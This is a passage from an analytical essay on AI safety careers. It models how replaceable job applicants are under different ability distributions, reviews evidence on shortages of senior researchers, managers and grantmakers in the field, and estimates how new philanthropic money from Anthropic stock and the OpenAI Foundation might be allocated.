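MacKinlay next works out how many people like Alice should try. In this part of the model, *n* people compete for a fixed number of posts, *K*. Their abilities are independent draws from the same distribution. Employers see each person's ability perfectly and hire the best *K*. One more applicant helps the field if she is better than someone who would otherwise have got a post. But because the number of posts is fixed, she also adds one more failed search, either her own or that of the person she displaces.

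A failed job search costs the field less than it costs the person searching. The estimate of the field's cost leaves out lost pay and counts only the good people stop doing while they search. For someone like Alice, that is six months of donations, or $9,000.

The benefit of another applicant depends on how unequal people are. Suppose first that ability follows an exponential distribution with mean *m*, in which most people are modestly productive and higher values become steadily rarer. The expected output of the best *K* people is

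total output = *Km* × (1 + 1/(*K* + 1) + 1/(*K* + 2) + … + 1/*n*)

The *n*th applicant adds the last term in the sum, *Km* ÷ *n*. With ten posts and a mean of $30,000 a year, the 100th applicant adds $3,000 a year. At Alice's discount rate that is worth $9,000, which equals the donations lost to a failed search. The best pool therefore has about 100 applicants, because each one beyond that costs the field more than she adds.

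### What Alice adds if she gets the job

Alice doesn't know how good she is compared with the other applicants. If she is a typical member of the pool, her chance of getting one of the posts is *K* ÷ *n*. She adds *Km* ÷ *n* on average by applying, and nothing if she fails, so her average contribution if she succeeds is

(*Km* ÷ *n*) ÷ (*K* ÷ *n*) = *m*

The size of the pool cancels out because, in an exponential distribution, people who exceed a given standard exceed it by *m* on average, however high the standard is. More competition raises the standard for getting a post, but successful newcomers still beat it by the same average margin.

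The visible output of the people hired still grows with the number of applicants. With ten posts, the average hire produces about 3.3*m* when 100 people apply and about 5.6*m* when 1,000 do. The counterfactual contribution stays at *m*, so its share of visible output falls from 31% to 18%. A hire who judged her impact by her own output would overestimate it threefold in the smaller pool and more than fivefold in the larger one.

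The ten also differ widely around the average of *m*. The best is about 2.9*m* ahead of the eleventh-ranked applicant, who would get a post if one of the ten withdrew, while the tenth is only 0.1*m* ahead. An applicant who learns that she narrowly got in should therefore expect to add much less than *m*.

With a mean of $30,000, the average hire from a pool of 100 produces $98,000 worth of good a year, close to the $100,000 on which Alice based her gamble. But only $30,000 of that would be her contribution, far less than the $78,000 the job costs her, so by her own standards the attempt wouldn't be worthwhile at any success rate.

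### If a few people are far better than the rest

The result changes if ability is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few people produce much of the total. MacKinlay uses the Fréchet distribution, whose shape parameter is smaller when the tail is heavier. In a large pool, the contribution of a newcomer who gets a post grows in proportion to the number of applicants raised to the power of 1 ÷ shape. With a shape of 2, ten times as many applicants make that contribution about 3.2 times as large.

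The table applies his formulas to ten posts, with a mean ability of $30,000 a year in every row and a cost of $9,000 for each failed search.

| Distribution of ability | Newcomer's yearly contribution if she gets a post, 100 applicants | The same, 1,000 applicants | Best number of applicants for the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | $30,000 | $30,000 | 100 |
| Fréchet, shape 2 | $53,000 | $167,000 | 310 |
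| Fréchet, shape 1.5 | $103,000 | $477,000 | 4,000 |

If output has a heavy-tailed distribution, beating 1,000 rivals to a post is evidence that you may be one of the exceptional people, and the person you displace probably isn't. Your contribution is also the same share of your apparent output however many people apply, at half with a shape parameter of 2 and two thirds with 1.5. Under these assumptions, more competition for a post doesn't make the winner more replaceable.

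80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) found a similar contrast by simulating random applicants in a spreadsheet. When ability followed a normal distribution, like height, the gap between the best applicant and the second best shrank as more people applied, and levelled out at around 0.3 standard deviations. With a lognormal distribution, the gap grew. The result depended on how fat the tail was, and with a thinner lognormal tail the gap stayed the same.

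Even with a heavy tail, the value of applying falls as the pool grows, because the chance of being hired falls faster than the value of being hired rises. With a shape parameter of 2, increasing the pool from 100 to 1,000 applicants cuts a typical applicant's chance from 10% to 1%, and her expected yearly contribution from about $5,300 to $1,700.

Heavy tails therefore help Alice less than they first appear to. With 1,000 applicants and a shape of 2, the job would leave her $89,000 a year better off, or $267,000 in total at her discount rate. She would still need about a 9% chance of getting it to justify spending $25,000 on the search, and a typical applicant has a 1% chance. She should spend the money only if she has good evidence that she is much better than a typical applicant.

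### Whether too many people would apply

MacKinlay argues that heavy tails would attract far too many applicants, even if they all counted only their counterfactual contribution. In one example, about 30,000 applicants would be best for the field, but over 400,000 would apply. He attributes this to the low cost of trying. By his figures, another application is worthwhile for Alice if its expected gain is $690 a year, but the field loses $18,000 a year in donations while she searches.

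These two numbers aren't comparable, because the $690 is for a single application and Alice can make 12 in the six months she takes off. He also treats an applicant's chance of success over the whole search as her chance on each application. If ten posts attract 1,000 people, each person has a 1% chance of ending up with one of them, however many applications she makes.

Over the same six months, the search costs Alice $25,000 and the field $9,000. An applicant who estimates her contribution correctly and subtracts her own costs will therefore give up sooner than is best for the field. Too many people may still apply if they mistake the job's whole output for their own contribution, a mistake MacKinlay also warns about, or if they overestimate their chances.

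### How unequal researchers are

In the table, the best number of applicants differs fortyfold between a light tail and a heavy one, and nobody has measured which is right for AI safety. Daniel and Todd's *How much does performance differ between people?* reviews studies of other kinds of work, in which the top 1% produced anything from about 3% to 80% of the total. It also reports that the top 0.5% of companies funded by the start-up investor Y Combinator account for more than two thirds of the total market value, and that the top 1% of bestselling authors stay on the New York Times list more than 25 times as long as the median author.

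People often say that the top 10% of scientists receive five times as many citations over their careers as the other 90%. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), a summary of the same review, describes such differences as important but often oversold.

Researchers' results can differ more than their abilities do. A researcher who wins an early grant can hire assistants, publish more and win the next grant more easily. If the runner-up had won that first grant, she might have had much of the same success. Zhukov, Tsiamyrtzis and Pavlidis, in *On the nature of human performance in competitive endeavors*, studied American biology and computer science faculty competing for federal research awards, along with fighter pilots and Olympic athletes. They note that heavy-tailed success is common, but that it is unclear when it comes from runaway dominance and when it comes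 from a fair opportunity to build up skill. Replaceability depends only on the part of the difference that would be lost if someone else got the post, and citation counts can't isolate that part.

Applicants probably also differ less from one another than people in general do. According to 80,000 Hours, people who would be very bad at a job seldom apply, and the most talented may be looking for something more senior. It cites evidence that output is normally distributed even in some complex jobs, such as medicine, but suspects that academic research has a heavier tail. Heavy tails are therefore more plausible for people who lead original research than for junior staff who carry out well-defined tasks.

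### How well employers can identify the best candidate

Even if a few applicants are exceptional, they are hard to replace only if employers can recognise them. In MacKinlay's model, employers make no mistakes. If employers instead chose at random, their hires would tend to be of average ability however many people applied, so an extra applicant of unknown ability would add nothing.

Real employers are somewhere in between. The MATS figures correspond to correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.6 between application data and mentors' ratings. If the correlation is 0.4 and both ability and assessment scores are normally distributed, a candidate who scores one standard deviation above the runner-up is, on average, only 0.4 standard deviations better at the job. 80,000 Hours tested a similar idea by multiplying each imaginary applicant's productivity by a random error, typically between 0.4 and 2.2.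 This narrowed the gap between the candidates the employer ranked first and second.

In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) concluded that the usual selection methods are still useful but predict job performance considerably less well than researchers had thought. Employers can observe the later performance only of people they hired, most of whom did well in the selection tests, and this makes the tests look less useful than they are. Psychologists therefore adjust the measured correlations between test results and performance upwards, and Sackett and colleagues found that earlier reviews had adjusted them too far.

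UCLA Anderson Review describes a model of recruiting in which rejected applicants apply to the next employer instead of leaving for other lines of work. The employers that pay best and judge candidates best get the people they want, and the others choose from those who remain. If AI safety hiring works this way, many of the 1,000 applicants to a less sought-after organisation are people whom other employers have already turned down, rather than the fresh draws from the whole field that the earlier model assumes. The best of them may therefore be less impressive than one would expect from that many applicants.

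### Posts that stay empty and people who go elsewhere

The model also fixes the number of posts at ten, so when there are at least ten acceptable applicants, every newcomer who is hired displaces somebody. But 80,000 Hours reports that organisations sometimes leave a position unfilled when their first choice turns it down. In a pool of 100 with exponential ability, an average hire whose post would otherwise have stayed empty adds her whole output of 3.3*m*, instead of the *m* she adds when she displaces someone.

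In the model, displaced applicants also produce nothing in AI safety. They return to their old jobs and, if they are like Alice, go back to donating. In practice, some will find other work in the field, possibly displacing someone else. If the person Alice displaces does an extra $20,000 worth of good a year elsewhere in the field, Alice's contribution rises from $30,000 to $50,000. That is still less than the job costs her, but more than the $18,000 she gives now.

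### Taking time off, donating and giving advice

MacKinlay recommends that most people in Alice's position keep donating unless they have strong evidence that they are exceptional. If ability is exponentially distributed and there are 100 applicants, her job search has an expected value of $9,000 to the field. The search would cost her $25,000, and donating that money instead would do nearly three times as much good. But few people would donate all the money they would have lived on while looking for a job. If Alice would otherwise give only her usual donations, both options are worth $9,000.

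A threefold difference isn't decisive either. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, which also tries to value such careers, recommends acting on such comparisons only if one option looks about five times better than the other, because the inputs are so uncertain.

Most of the cost comes from taking time off, so Alice could keep her job while applying for several others. She would go on donating, and she would learn something about her chances from rejections or interviews. MacKinlay also suggests applying for a career-transition grant and staying in her current job if the funder refuses. A refusal is weak evidence when funders can't judge applicants well, but applying costs Alice much less than six months without pay.

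Even a successful job search can take a lot of time. In *From Comfort Zone to Frontiers of Impact*, Chapman describes leaving a 30-year career in urban planning and nonprofit leadership at 57. By the end of 2024, Chapman had spent about 740 hours on the move, or more than 18 full-time weeks, including meetings with about 140 people and 21 job applications. Chapman became operations director at MATS in June 2025, according to *Update From Comfort Zone to Frontiers of Impact*. People who give up after a similar effort are less likely to publish an account of it, so the time typically spent on an unsuccessful search is unknown.

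*Stop Applying And Get To Work*, written by someone who spent about seven months applying for jobs and fellowships, advises people in that position to find work that needs doing and start on it without waiting for approval. The advice is meant for self-motivated people with enough money to fall back on. Someone who follows it displaces no other applicant, but nobody has checked that the work is useful or that the person is good at it, as a competent employer would have tried to do.

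Careers advisers could reduce wasted attempts by publishing how often the people they encourage succeed. They don't bear the losses when those people fail, and MacKinlay argues that this rewards them for increasing applications whether or not it leads to better hires. He wants employers to publish acceptance rates for each stage and level of seniority, and to tell rejected candidates roughly where they ranked. Advisers would record their predictions about candidates and check them against the results.

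Success rates alone aren't enough to tell whether the field has too many applicants. A 1% acceptance rate is wasteful if ability is exponentially distributed, but may be worthwhile if the distribution has a very heavy tail. Employers could get some evidence by checking whether they hire better people when more apply. If applications for ten posts doubled from 100 to 200, the average hire should produce about 21% more if ability is exponentially distributed, but 41% more if it follows a Fréchet distribution with shape 2. Detecting that difference would take many hiring rounds and a good measure of job performance.

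Organisations could also make each attempt less work. *New talent is coming to AI safety* proposes joint recruitment rounds, shared lists of candidates who have already passed an assessment, and short trials that don't commit either side. Several employers could then use the same assessment, and a strong runner-up for one post could get an offer for another without starting again.

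## What the evidence shows about talent shortages

Shared assessments are useful only if there are strong runners-up to refer to other employers, and many AI safety employers say that strong candidates are scarce even when hundreds of people apply. This could happen if most applicants need training and supervision to do useful work, and employers have nobody to provide it. The evidence mostly supports this explanation, but much of it comes from employers and from organisations that train people for them.

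### Early surveys of employers

Employers already reported a shortage when the field was much smaller. 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) surveyed people at effective altruist organisations, and 37 of them, about two thirds of those asked, responded. They rated how much a lack of talent or funding held their organisations back on a scale of 0 to 4, and talent averaged 2.8 and funding 1.5. Some respondents worked on AI safety and others on animal welfare or global health, so the averages describe the wider movement.

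Respondents also estimated how much money would make up for losing a typical recent hire for three years. The median was $450,000 for a junior hire and $3 million for a senior one, far more than typical salaries. It is odd that the organisations didn't hire faster if staff were worth that much. 80,000 Hours pointed out that the question was about people the employer had already vetted and trained, and that the search for the next hire could be worth quite a bit less. It had little confidence in the figures and later warned job-seekers and funders not to rely on them.

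In 2019 the Centre for Effective Altruism put similar questions to 56 people, most of them invited to a forum for the movement's leaders, and 33 replied. Their ratings of talent and funding had hardly changed. Most of their comments about what else held their organisations back were about managing, supervising or training people. One respondent said their organisation could have hired more researchers if it had been able to supervise them better. Another found it much harder to train people for new kinds of work than to find good candidates. The organisers acknowledged in the comments on *EA Leaders Forum survey on EA priorities data and analysis* that the sample wasn't representative even of effective altruism.

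80,000 Hours drew the same distinction that year in *Think twice before talking about talent gaps*. An organisation can have enough money and skilled applicants, but too few managers to take on more people. 80,000 Hours also decided that naming the particular skills a problem lacks was more useful than speaking of a general talent constraint.

The skills in demand can change quickly. Employers wanted web developers in 2016, but few mentioned them by 2018. Operations staff, who keep an organisation running, topped the 2018 list and came sixth in 2019. More recent surveys of this kind are small. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey* had 25 respondents at a similar forum and only seven from other organisations.

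### Too few people to supervise newcomers

The best evidence about AI safety itself comes from two sets of interviews by MATS. In early 2024, yams (a username), Jones and colleagues held anonymous interviews with 31 people, including senior researchers, organisation leaders and funders. In late 2025, MATS interviewed another 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Both studies mainly covered technical research and summarised what interviewees said, without counting vacancies or failed searches.

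According to the 2025 interviews, many talented juniors want to join the field, but a senior researcher can supervise only a few of them well. An organisation may therefore have money for more staff but be unable to use them. Such an organisation hires only people who need little supervision, usually experienced researchers who can choose their own projects.

A simple model shows how this affects the value of one more applicant. If *S* senior researchers can each supervise up to *s* juniors, and *J* juniors could do good work under supervision, then

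juniors employed = the smaller of *J* and *s* × *S*

Suppose an organisation has four senior researchers who can each supervise five juniors, and 60 suitable juniors apply. It hires 20 and turns away 40. Another junior applicant would not create a new post and could at best replace someone slightly weaker. A fifth senior researcher would contribute her own work and make room for five more juniors. Counting applications would reveal the surplus of juniors but not the shortage of senior researchers.

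In the comments on the 2024 study, yams estimated that one manager allows five to ten more hires and is "worth" 2.5 to 5 of them, because the manager is responsible for about half of the team's output. This method of dividing credit resembles a Shapley value. If the employer could not otherwise have hired the team, the manager's counterfactual impact is the team's whole output, minus what its members would have produced elsewhere.

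The model is too rigid, since some juniors need less help than others and colleagues can help one another. It also doesn't fit every employer. MATS found that some large organisations had the capacity to grow, but that internal headcount limits prevented them from hiring. There is also no shortage of people willing to supervise. MATS accepted only 27% of mentor applicants for its winter 2026 programme, so it lacks either mentors who meet its standards or places for them.

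A bad hire uses up scarce supervision, so employers want evidence from people they trust. In the 2025 interviews, a reference from a known colleague who had worked with the candidate counted for more than credentials, job interviews or even publications. Ordinary academic references counted for little because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

Admissions data from summer 2026 are consistent with this, but the effect is modest. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking* reports that mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants who had a referee from an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of those who didn't. Part of the gap is probably because people with such referees tend to have more relevant experience. Having such a referee isn't essential, since 140 of the 189 applicants mentors ranked had none.

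### Three types of researcher and the effect of automation

yams and colleagues divided researchers into three types. Connectors develop new ideas and lines of research. Iterators run experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next one. Amplifiers understand research well enough to do some of it, but contribute most by managing people and projects or by communicating. The table shows which types each kind of employer, or funder in the case of independent research, wanted most in 2024.

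| Where the researcher would work | Most wanted | Next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at leading AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

Few employers wanted Connectors. Most small organisations had been founded by a Connector to pursue a particular idea, so they already had one. One interviewee said there were plenty of "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good. But a reader objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Employers can say which posts they want to fill, but they are badly placed to judge whether the field needs new lines of research that would compete with their own.

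In late 2025 employers still wanted Iterators, but most of the technical organisations that MATS interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the daily running of experiments. They expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. They instead wanted people with "research taste", the judgement to pick promising questions and plan projects without constant guidance.

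Some teams at leading AI companies were using AI agents to build entire software features. Experienced engineers noticed when the agents' code was badly designed and told the agents how to fix it. Junior engineers often accepted the code as it was, and someone had to rewrite it later. Automation had therefore made experience more valuable, at least with the tools of 2025.

AI also lets more people do the engineering that research requires, according to the introduction to *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with MATS co-director Ryan Kidd. Someone who can run experiments but needs to be told which ones to run is then easier to replace with another applicant or with software.

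If employers hire fewer juniors because AI runs the experiments, the shortage of senior researchers could get worse in the long run. Iterators often develop good judgement by running many experiments, and fewer people would develop it this way, though they might learn as much by directing AI agents.

But the forecasts are uncertain. The people interviewed in 2024 disagreed about what the field would need later, and when a reader asked how well that study had held up, the 2025 study's author replied that MATS hadn't formally checked. The same reader worried that people might train as Connectors or Amplifiers for jobs that never appeared. Employers who expect to value good judgement more won't necessarily create jobs for it.

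### How many people the fellowships produce

Much of what is known about other roles and programmes comes from the 2026 review of hiring, which a newcomer to the field compiled from about three years of published material and some unpublished research and conversations. The estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical research fellowships in 2026 also comes from this review.

Programmes with acceptance rates below 3% can produce so many fellows because these rates are calculated per application, not per person. Suppose that 1,000 people all apply to the same ten fellowships, each with 30 places. Each fellowship accepts 3% of its applicants, but if nobody takes more than one place, 300 of the 1,000 people get in somewhere.

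Competition has increased. MATS accepted a third of applicants in summer 2022 and made offers to 5.7% in summer 2026. Even when the rate was about 15%, Kidd described many rejected applicants as very proficient researchers or engineers.

The number of places is also growing. MATS is moving from two fellowships a year to three, and OpenAI started a safety fellowship in September 2026.

Employers would struggle to hire all these fellows if each junior needed a supervisor. McAleese counted about 600 technical researchers in 2025. Suppose 100 of them supervise the other 500, five each, and a tenth of the juniors become able to supervise each year. The 50 new supervisors would make room for 250 more juniors, and their promotions would free another 50 junior posts. That gives 300 junior openings a year for 2,000 or more fellows.

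The mismatch is probably smaller than this suggests, because some people complete several fellowships, some already work in the field and others go back to university. Still, reports of a talent shortage aren't good evidence that employers need more junior researchers.

### Which roles are hard to fill

The evidence of a shortage is strongest for senior researchers. Both MATS studies and the 2026 review support this, but the review relies heavily on MATS, so it is not an independent check.

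Research managers help researchers plan and carry out projects, and they don't need to be outstanding researchers themselves. In a comment on the 2024 study, someone from Anthropic's interpretability team called management the team's most important vacancy and said it had been hard to fill. The team wanted experience in research or engineering, skill at managing people and enthusiasm for its own research programme. yams expected that if the shortage became severe, Anthropic would relax these requirements, as Google DeepMind had done by separating people management from research leadership. Part of this shortage therefore depends on how employers design the job.

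The evidence of a shortage of security specialists, who protect AI models and company systems from theft or attack, is mostly about demand. The review cites one analysis which found that nearly half of the AI company posts on 80,000 Hours' job board required security skills. Few programmes within AI safety train people for this work. But 80,000 Hours chooses which jobs to list, and the number of openings doesn't show how hard they are to fill. AI systems that can find security flaws may also change which skills employers need.

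Policy employers told MATS that many technically strong candidates don't understand how government works. They may not know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or how officials make policy. Much of this is hard to learn from books, so employers value direct experience in government. Some posts also require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a move to Washington or Brussels, which further reduces the number of eligible candidates. However, MATS interviewed few policy employers, and the most detailed public study found in the review dates from 2023. People who combine government experience with technical knowledge are plausibly scarce, but nobody has shown how scarce they are.

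Employers can often hire operations staff such as accountants and lawyers from outside the field, but they find it harder to fill roles that need knowledge of AI safety, such as running a research programme. The most serious shortage seems to be of heads of operations, because an organisation without one may be unable to hire anybody else. Employers say they have to choose between committed juniors and experienced people who don't share their aims. Much of the review's evidence for this comes from anecdotes and five unpublished interviews with senior operations professionals.

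There is hardly any evidence on whether AI safety has a shortage of founders. The reviewer suspected that the field needed more of them but found no solid data, and none of the field's start-up incubators had reported a shortage of promising applicants. MATS added a track for founders and field-builders in autumn 2026, which suggests that it sees a need. A shortage of leaders can also be hard to see, because a researcher may take over an organisation out of duty when nobody suitable applies. This fills the post, but the field loses a researcher and the new leader may manage poorly. There is better evidence for a shortage of grantmakers, which raises separate questions about new money.

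### Experienced people from other fields

Many people with long careers elsewhere find it very hard to enter AI safety, though they should be able to help if employers lack experienced staff. The 2026 interviews about hiring were with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people who lead organisations or recruit for them. One senior candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a post managing a small team. Another offered to volunteer and still struggled to get in. Seven of the professionals said they had reached a point where they couldn't keep trying.

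Part of the problem is that employers and candidates look for different evidence of ability. Some employers screened for attendance at AI safety events, participation in well-known programmes or familiarity with the field's vocabulary. Three organisations found it hard to interpret credentials from outside the field, and nine candidates didn't know what employers wanted to see. A public health worker with more than 20 years' experience, most of it in government, said several people had dismissed former government employees as too rigid for AI safety. But policy employers told MATS that direct government experience was missing.

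Employers also had reasons for caution. One found that candidates with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obviously relevant background did very well. Most of the professionals had come forward after an earlier article about obstacles to entering the field, so people with bad experiences were probably overrepresented. The interviews show that some experienced people have trouble getting fair consideration, but not how many of them would have been good at the jobs.

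These cases affect how a senior applicant should judge her replaceability. If an employer can't recognise suitable outsiders, a post may stay open even though someone could fill it well. An applicant who gets past the screening may then be very hard to replace, because the employer would probably not have recognised the next suitable outsider.

### Why employers may overstate shortages

Employers know which posts they can't fill, but they have little reason to consider whether someone would do more good elsewhere. 80,000 Hours noted that respondents to the 2018 survey didn't consider what else their staff or their donors' money could achieve, so their estimates of a hire's value were too high for a funder to use.

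When organisations say they can't find anyone, they may also mean they can't find anyone at the salary they offer. An organisation that really valued a junior hire at $450,000 over three years could offer much more than usual. If higher pay wouldn't attract better applicants, the skill is scarce, at least for now. If it would, the organisation either lacks the money or is unwilling to pay what the work is worth to it. The interview studies don't distinguish between these cases.

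Organisations that train people also have an interest in reporting a shortage, because it helps them raise money, and they publish most of the data. Both MATS studies ended with an invitation to donate. However, MATS's main finding in 2025 was that employers lacked the capacity to take on more juniors. Because this is awkward for a programme that trains many juniors, it is more credible than a general call for more talent would be.

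Vacancy records would be better evidence. Employers could publish how long jobs stay open, how often they readvertise and how many applicants they would have been happy to hire. For each failed search, they could say whether candidates lacked skill, wanted more money or needed too much supervision. None of the studies described here collected such records systematically.

### What MATS's alumni figures can show

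MATS publishes more about its results than most training programmes. Kidd reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 work on AI safety and that 10% founded organisations or teams. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go*, an analysis of more than 600 alumni of several fellowships, gives a similar figure of about 80%. However, it covers only people who mentioned a fellowship on LinkedIn, and it relies partly on subjective judgements about who works in AI safety.

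Such figures depend on who replies and what counts as working in the field. In 2024, 72 alumni of MATS's first four programmes (46%) answered a survey. Of these, 78% were working on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, with 49% in jobs or internships and 29% doing independent research. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if none of those who didn't reply worked on alignment, to 90%, if all of them did.

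Results soon after a programme can be less impressive. Of a group who stayed at MATS for an extension in 2024, 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months of finishing, a third were doing independent research and 17% had not found employment.

These percentages describe what alumni do, but MATS's counterfactual effect depends on what they would have done without it. In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents said that their publications "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. "Possibly" is a very weak claim, and the combined figure doesn't show how many people chose "probably". People also find it hard to judge what they would otherwise have done.

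30% of alumni would have attended without a stipend, which suggests that many would have tried to enter the field anyway. It may also mean that they expected to learn a lot. Kidd has argued that the right comparison is with junior researchers who get funding and move to a research hub in the hope of finding a mentor.

A stronger method would compare people who got in with those who nearly did, such as the 126 people whom MATS offered places in summer 2026 and the 63 on its waiting list. If 80% of the people with offers worked in AI safety 18 months later, compared with 60% of those on the waiting list, the difference of 20 percentage points would amount to about 25 of the 126 people. With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 6 to 34 points, so MATS would need to combine several years' results for a precise estimate.

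The two groups would also differ in other ways, because mentors preferred the people who got offers. MATS could reduce this problem by comparing only applicants just above and just below the cut-off, or by choosing among them at random. Random choice would be reasonably fair if selectors can't tell these applicants apart, but MATS's mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and some might object. If many people on the waiting list joined other fellowships, the comparison would show how much more MATS helps than those programmes do, rather than how much it helps compared with no training.

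Even a good comparison of careers would not show how much the field grew. If 15 of the 25 extra people took posts that equally good applicants would otherwise have filled, the field gained only ten workers, plus anything useful the displaced applicants did elsewhere. In a 2025 survey, alumni credited MATS with improving their skills (32 people), strengthening their CVs (30), and providing professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). Better skills make a person more productive, but a better CV or reference may only move her ahead of another applicant, unless it also helps employers choose better people or spend less time looking for them.

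Even if the people on the waiting list catch up a year later, MATS has still added about 25 person-years of work, though it has not permanently added 25 people to the field. An evaluation specialist who examined 17 AI safety training programmes in 2026 found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group.

A comparison near the cut-off could also miss MATS's largest effects. One alumnus said that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, would not exist without MATS. If a few exceptional fellows account for much of a programme's impact, comparing borderline applicants is a poor way to estimate its total value. MATS would need to study those exceptional cases and ask founders, early staff and funders what they would otherwise have done. For ordinary jobs, it could ask the employer at the time of hiring who the other finalists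 were and whether the post would otherwise have stayed empty.

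## New money and the shortage of people to allocate it

Coefficient Giving writes in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that when a strong candidate turns down a job there as an AI grantmaker, the foundation often hires nobody else, and that it routinely hires fewer people than planned in its hiring rounds. With too few grantmakers, a large increase in donations may achieve little at first, because nobody has time to work out where the money should go.

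### Pledges, saleable shares and gifts already made

Much of the expected money is Anthropic stock. In March 2026, Transformer estimated that the company's seven founders had pledged a combined $37.8 billion, based on a February valuation of $380 billion and a Forbes estimate that each founder owned about 1.8% of the company. Both inputs are out of date. Anthropic listed in November at about $1.5 trillion. After its October filing, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) put the founders' combined holding at about 1.69 billion shares, or roughly 1.4% of the company each. At the closing price on November 23, the pledged 80% of those shares was worth $118 billion, three times Transformer's estimate.

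The table separates the founders' pledges from Anthropic's other charitable commitments. The employee figures are TechCrunch's estimates, which Canelakes reports, adjusted to the same closing price.

| Source | Value on November 23 | How firm it is | When it can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | The company has contributed the shares | No timetable yet |
| Employees' pledges | $21 billion | Pledged through the company's donation programme | Mostly from spring 2027 |
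| Company's matching gifts | $49 billion | Depend on the employees' pledges | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Founders' pledges | $118 billion | Voluntary and revocable | Partly from about May 2027, the rest by November |

Anthropic estimates that these commitments total roughly 20% of its shares, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). How much will go to AI safety is unknown. The Public Benefit Fund is the firmest commitment, but Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) gives AI's effects on workers as the example of what the fund might address, and describes safety research as work the company does in-house. The employees' money looks more promising for AI safety organisations because many of the donors know the field.

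The gifts and commitments Anthropic has already made are far smaller. Canelakes lists $200 million for research and action on the labour market, $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers at nonprofits, and $50 million for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area. Another $40 million went to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Of the four, only this clearly counts as AI safety funding, and it is political spending rather than charity.

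The OpenAI Foundation is the other big source of new money. It owns about a quarter of OpenAI, a stake worth roughly $220 billion at the company's spring 2026 valuation of about $850 billion. In October 2025 it announced an initial $25 billion commitment to health and "AI resilience", without saying how it would divide the money. AI resilience overlaps with AI safety, but the forecast of $250 million for the field in 2026 is only 1% of the $25 billion.

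If a tenth of the Anthropic employees' pledges and matching gifts went to AI safety over five years, the field would receive $1.4 billion a year from them, close to the $1.8 billion forecast for all philanthropic giving to AI safety in 2026.

### What more money does to the value of a dollar or a worker

Suppose funding triples while the number of workers stays the same, and a field's effective resources are again the square root of funding times the square root of talent. The table shows the value of the next dollar and the next worker as a percentage of their value before the increase.

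| How progress grows | Next dollar | Next worker |
|---|---|---|
| With the logarithm of effective resources | 33% | 100% |
| In proportion to effective resources | 58% | 173% |

On either assumption, new money makes earning to give less valuable, and it doesn't make direct work less valuable. But the formula treats money as useful the moment a donor makes it available. In practice, someone usually has to investigate a project before a foundation will pay for it. If donors offer *M* dollars a year, and *G* grantmakers can each handle *g* dollars, then

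yearly grants = the smaller of *M* and *g* × *G*

Suppose 45 grantmakers can each allocate $40 million a year, or $1.8 billion in total, and donors offer $3 billion, leaving $1.2 billion unspent. Another dollar from donors would have no effect that year, whereas another grantmaker would allow $40 million more to be spent. This model is too rigid, since a grantmaker can renew a large grant faster than she can assess a new organisation, and a donor who already knows a good project can fund it directly. But it does explain how a field can have billions of dollars on offer while good projects go unfunded.

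### How many grantmakers there are

In March 2026 Julian Hazell, who had just left Coefficient Giving after two and a half years as a grantmaker, estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide were investigating and recommending AI safety grants. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. Including people who lead or advise on grantmaking programmes would raise it to perhaps 70 to 90. If the forecasts for 2026 are right, each of the 30 to 60 is responsible for $30–60 million in grants that year. Coefficient Giving expects a new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in their first year, and possibly more than $100 million.

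The individual teams are tiny. In November 2025, Coefficient Giving's technical safety team had three grant investigators for more than $140 million a year. Longview Philanthropy had six grantmakers working on AI, and its grantmaking staff grew from four to ten within a year. Both organisations have probably changed since.

Hazell regularly saw plausibly fundable proposals wait too long or get rejected, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. Many potentially promising ideas for new projects also never received serious consideration. Coefficient Giving closed an open call for AI governance proposals so that its staff could spend more time on "active" grantmaking, in which they identify a gap, recruit a founder and help start an organisation to fill it. This takes far more staff time per dollar than assessing applications, but it can also have more effect, because the project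 might not exist without the grantmaker.

A small early grant can matter a great deal too. Coefficient Giving's first grant to the programme that became MATS was $250,000 in 2019, when some people at Stanford were running it as a side project. The first cohort had five fellows, and the programme had no permanent full-time staff. This example was chosen because it succeeded, so it is weak evidence about typical grants. Hazell says that many of the best cases are too sensitive to publish.

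Whether a few dozen grantmakers is too few depends on how many people could do good work if someone paid them, and nobody has counted those people. The field has about 1,400 workers, or roughly 30 per grantmaker, but this seemingly generous ratio is a poor guide because most of those workers already have funding.

The writer Scott Alexander made a better objection in the comments on Coefficient Giving's recruitment post. The Survival and Flourishing Fund sometimes hires people, including him, to assess charities for a month or two, and they direct millions of dollars using fairly simple judgements about which groups seem good and underfunded. He argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving could do the same, and if it doesn't, the Survival and Flourishing Fund is doing harm and should stop.

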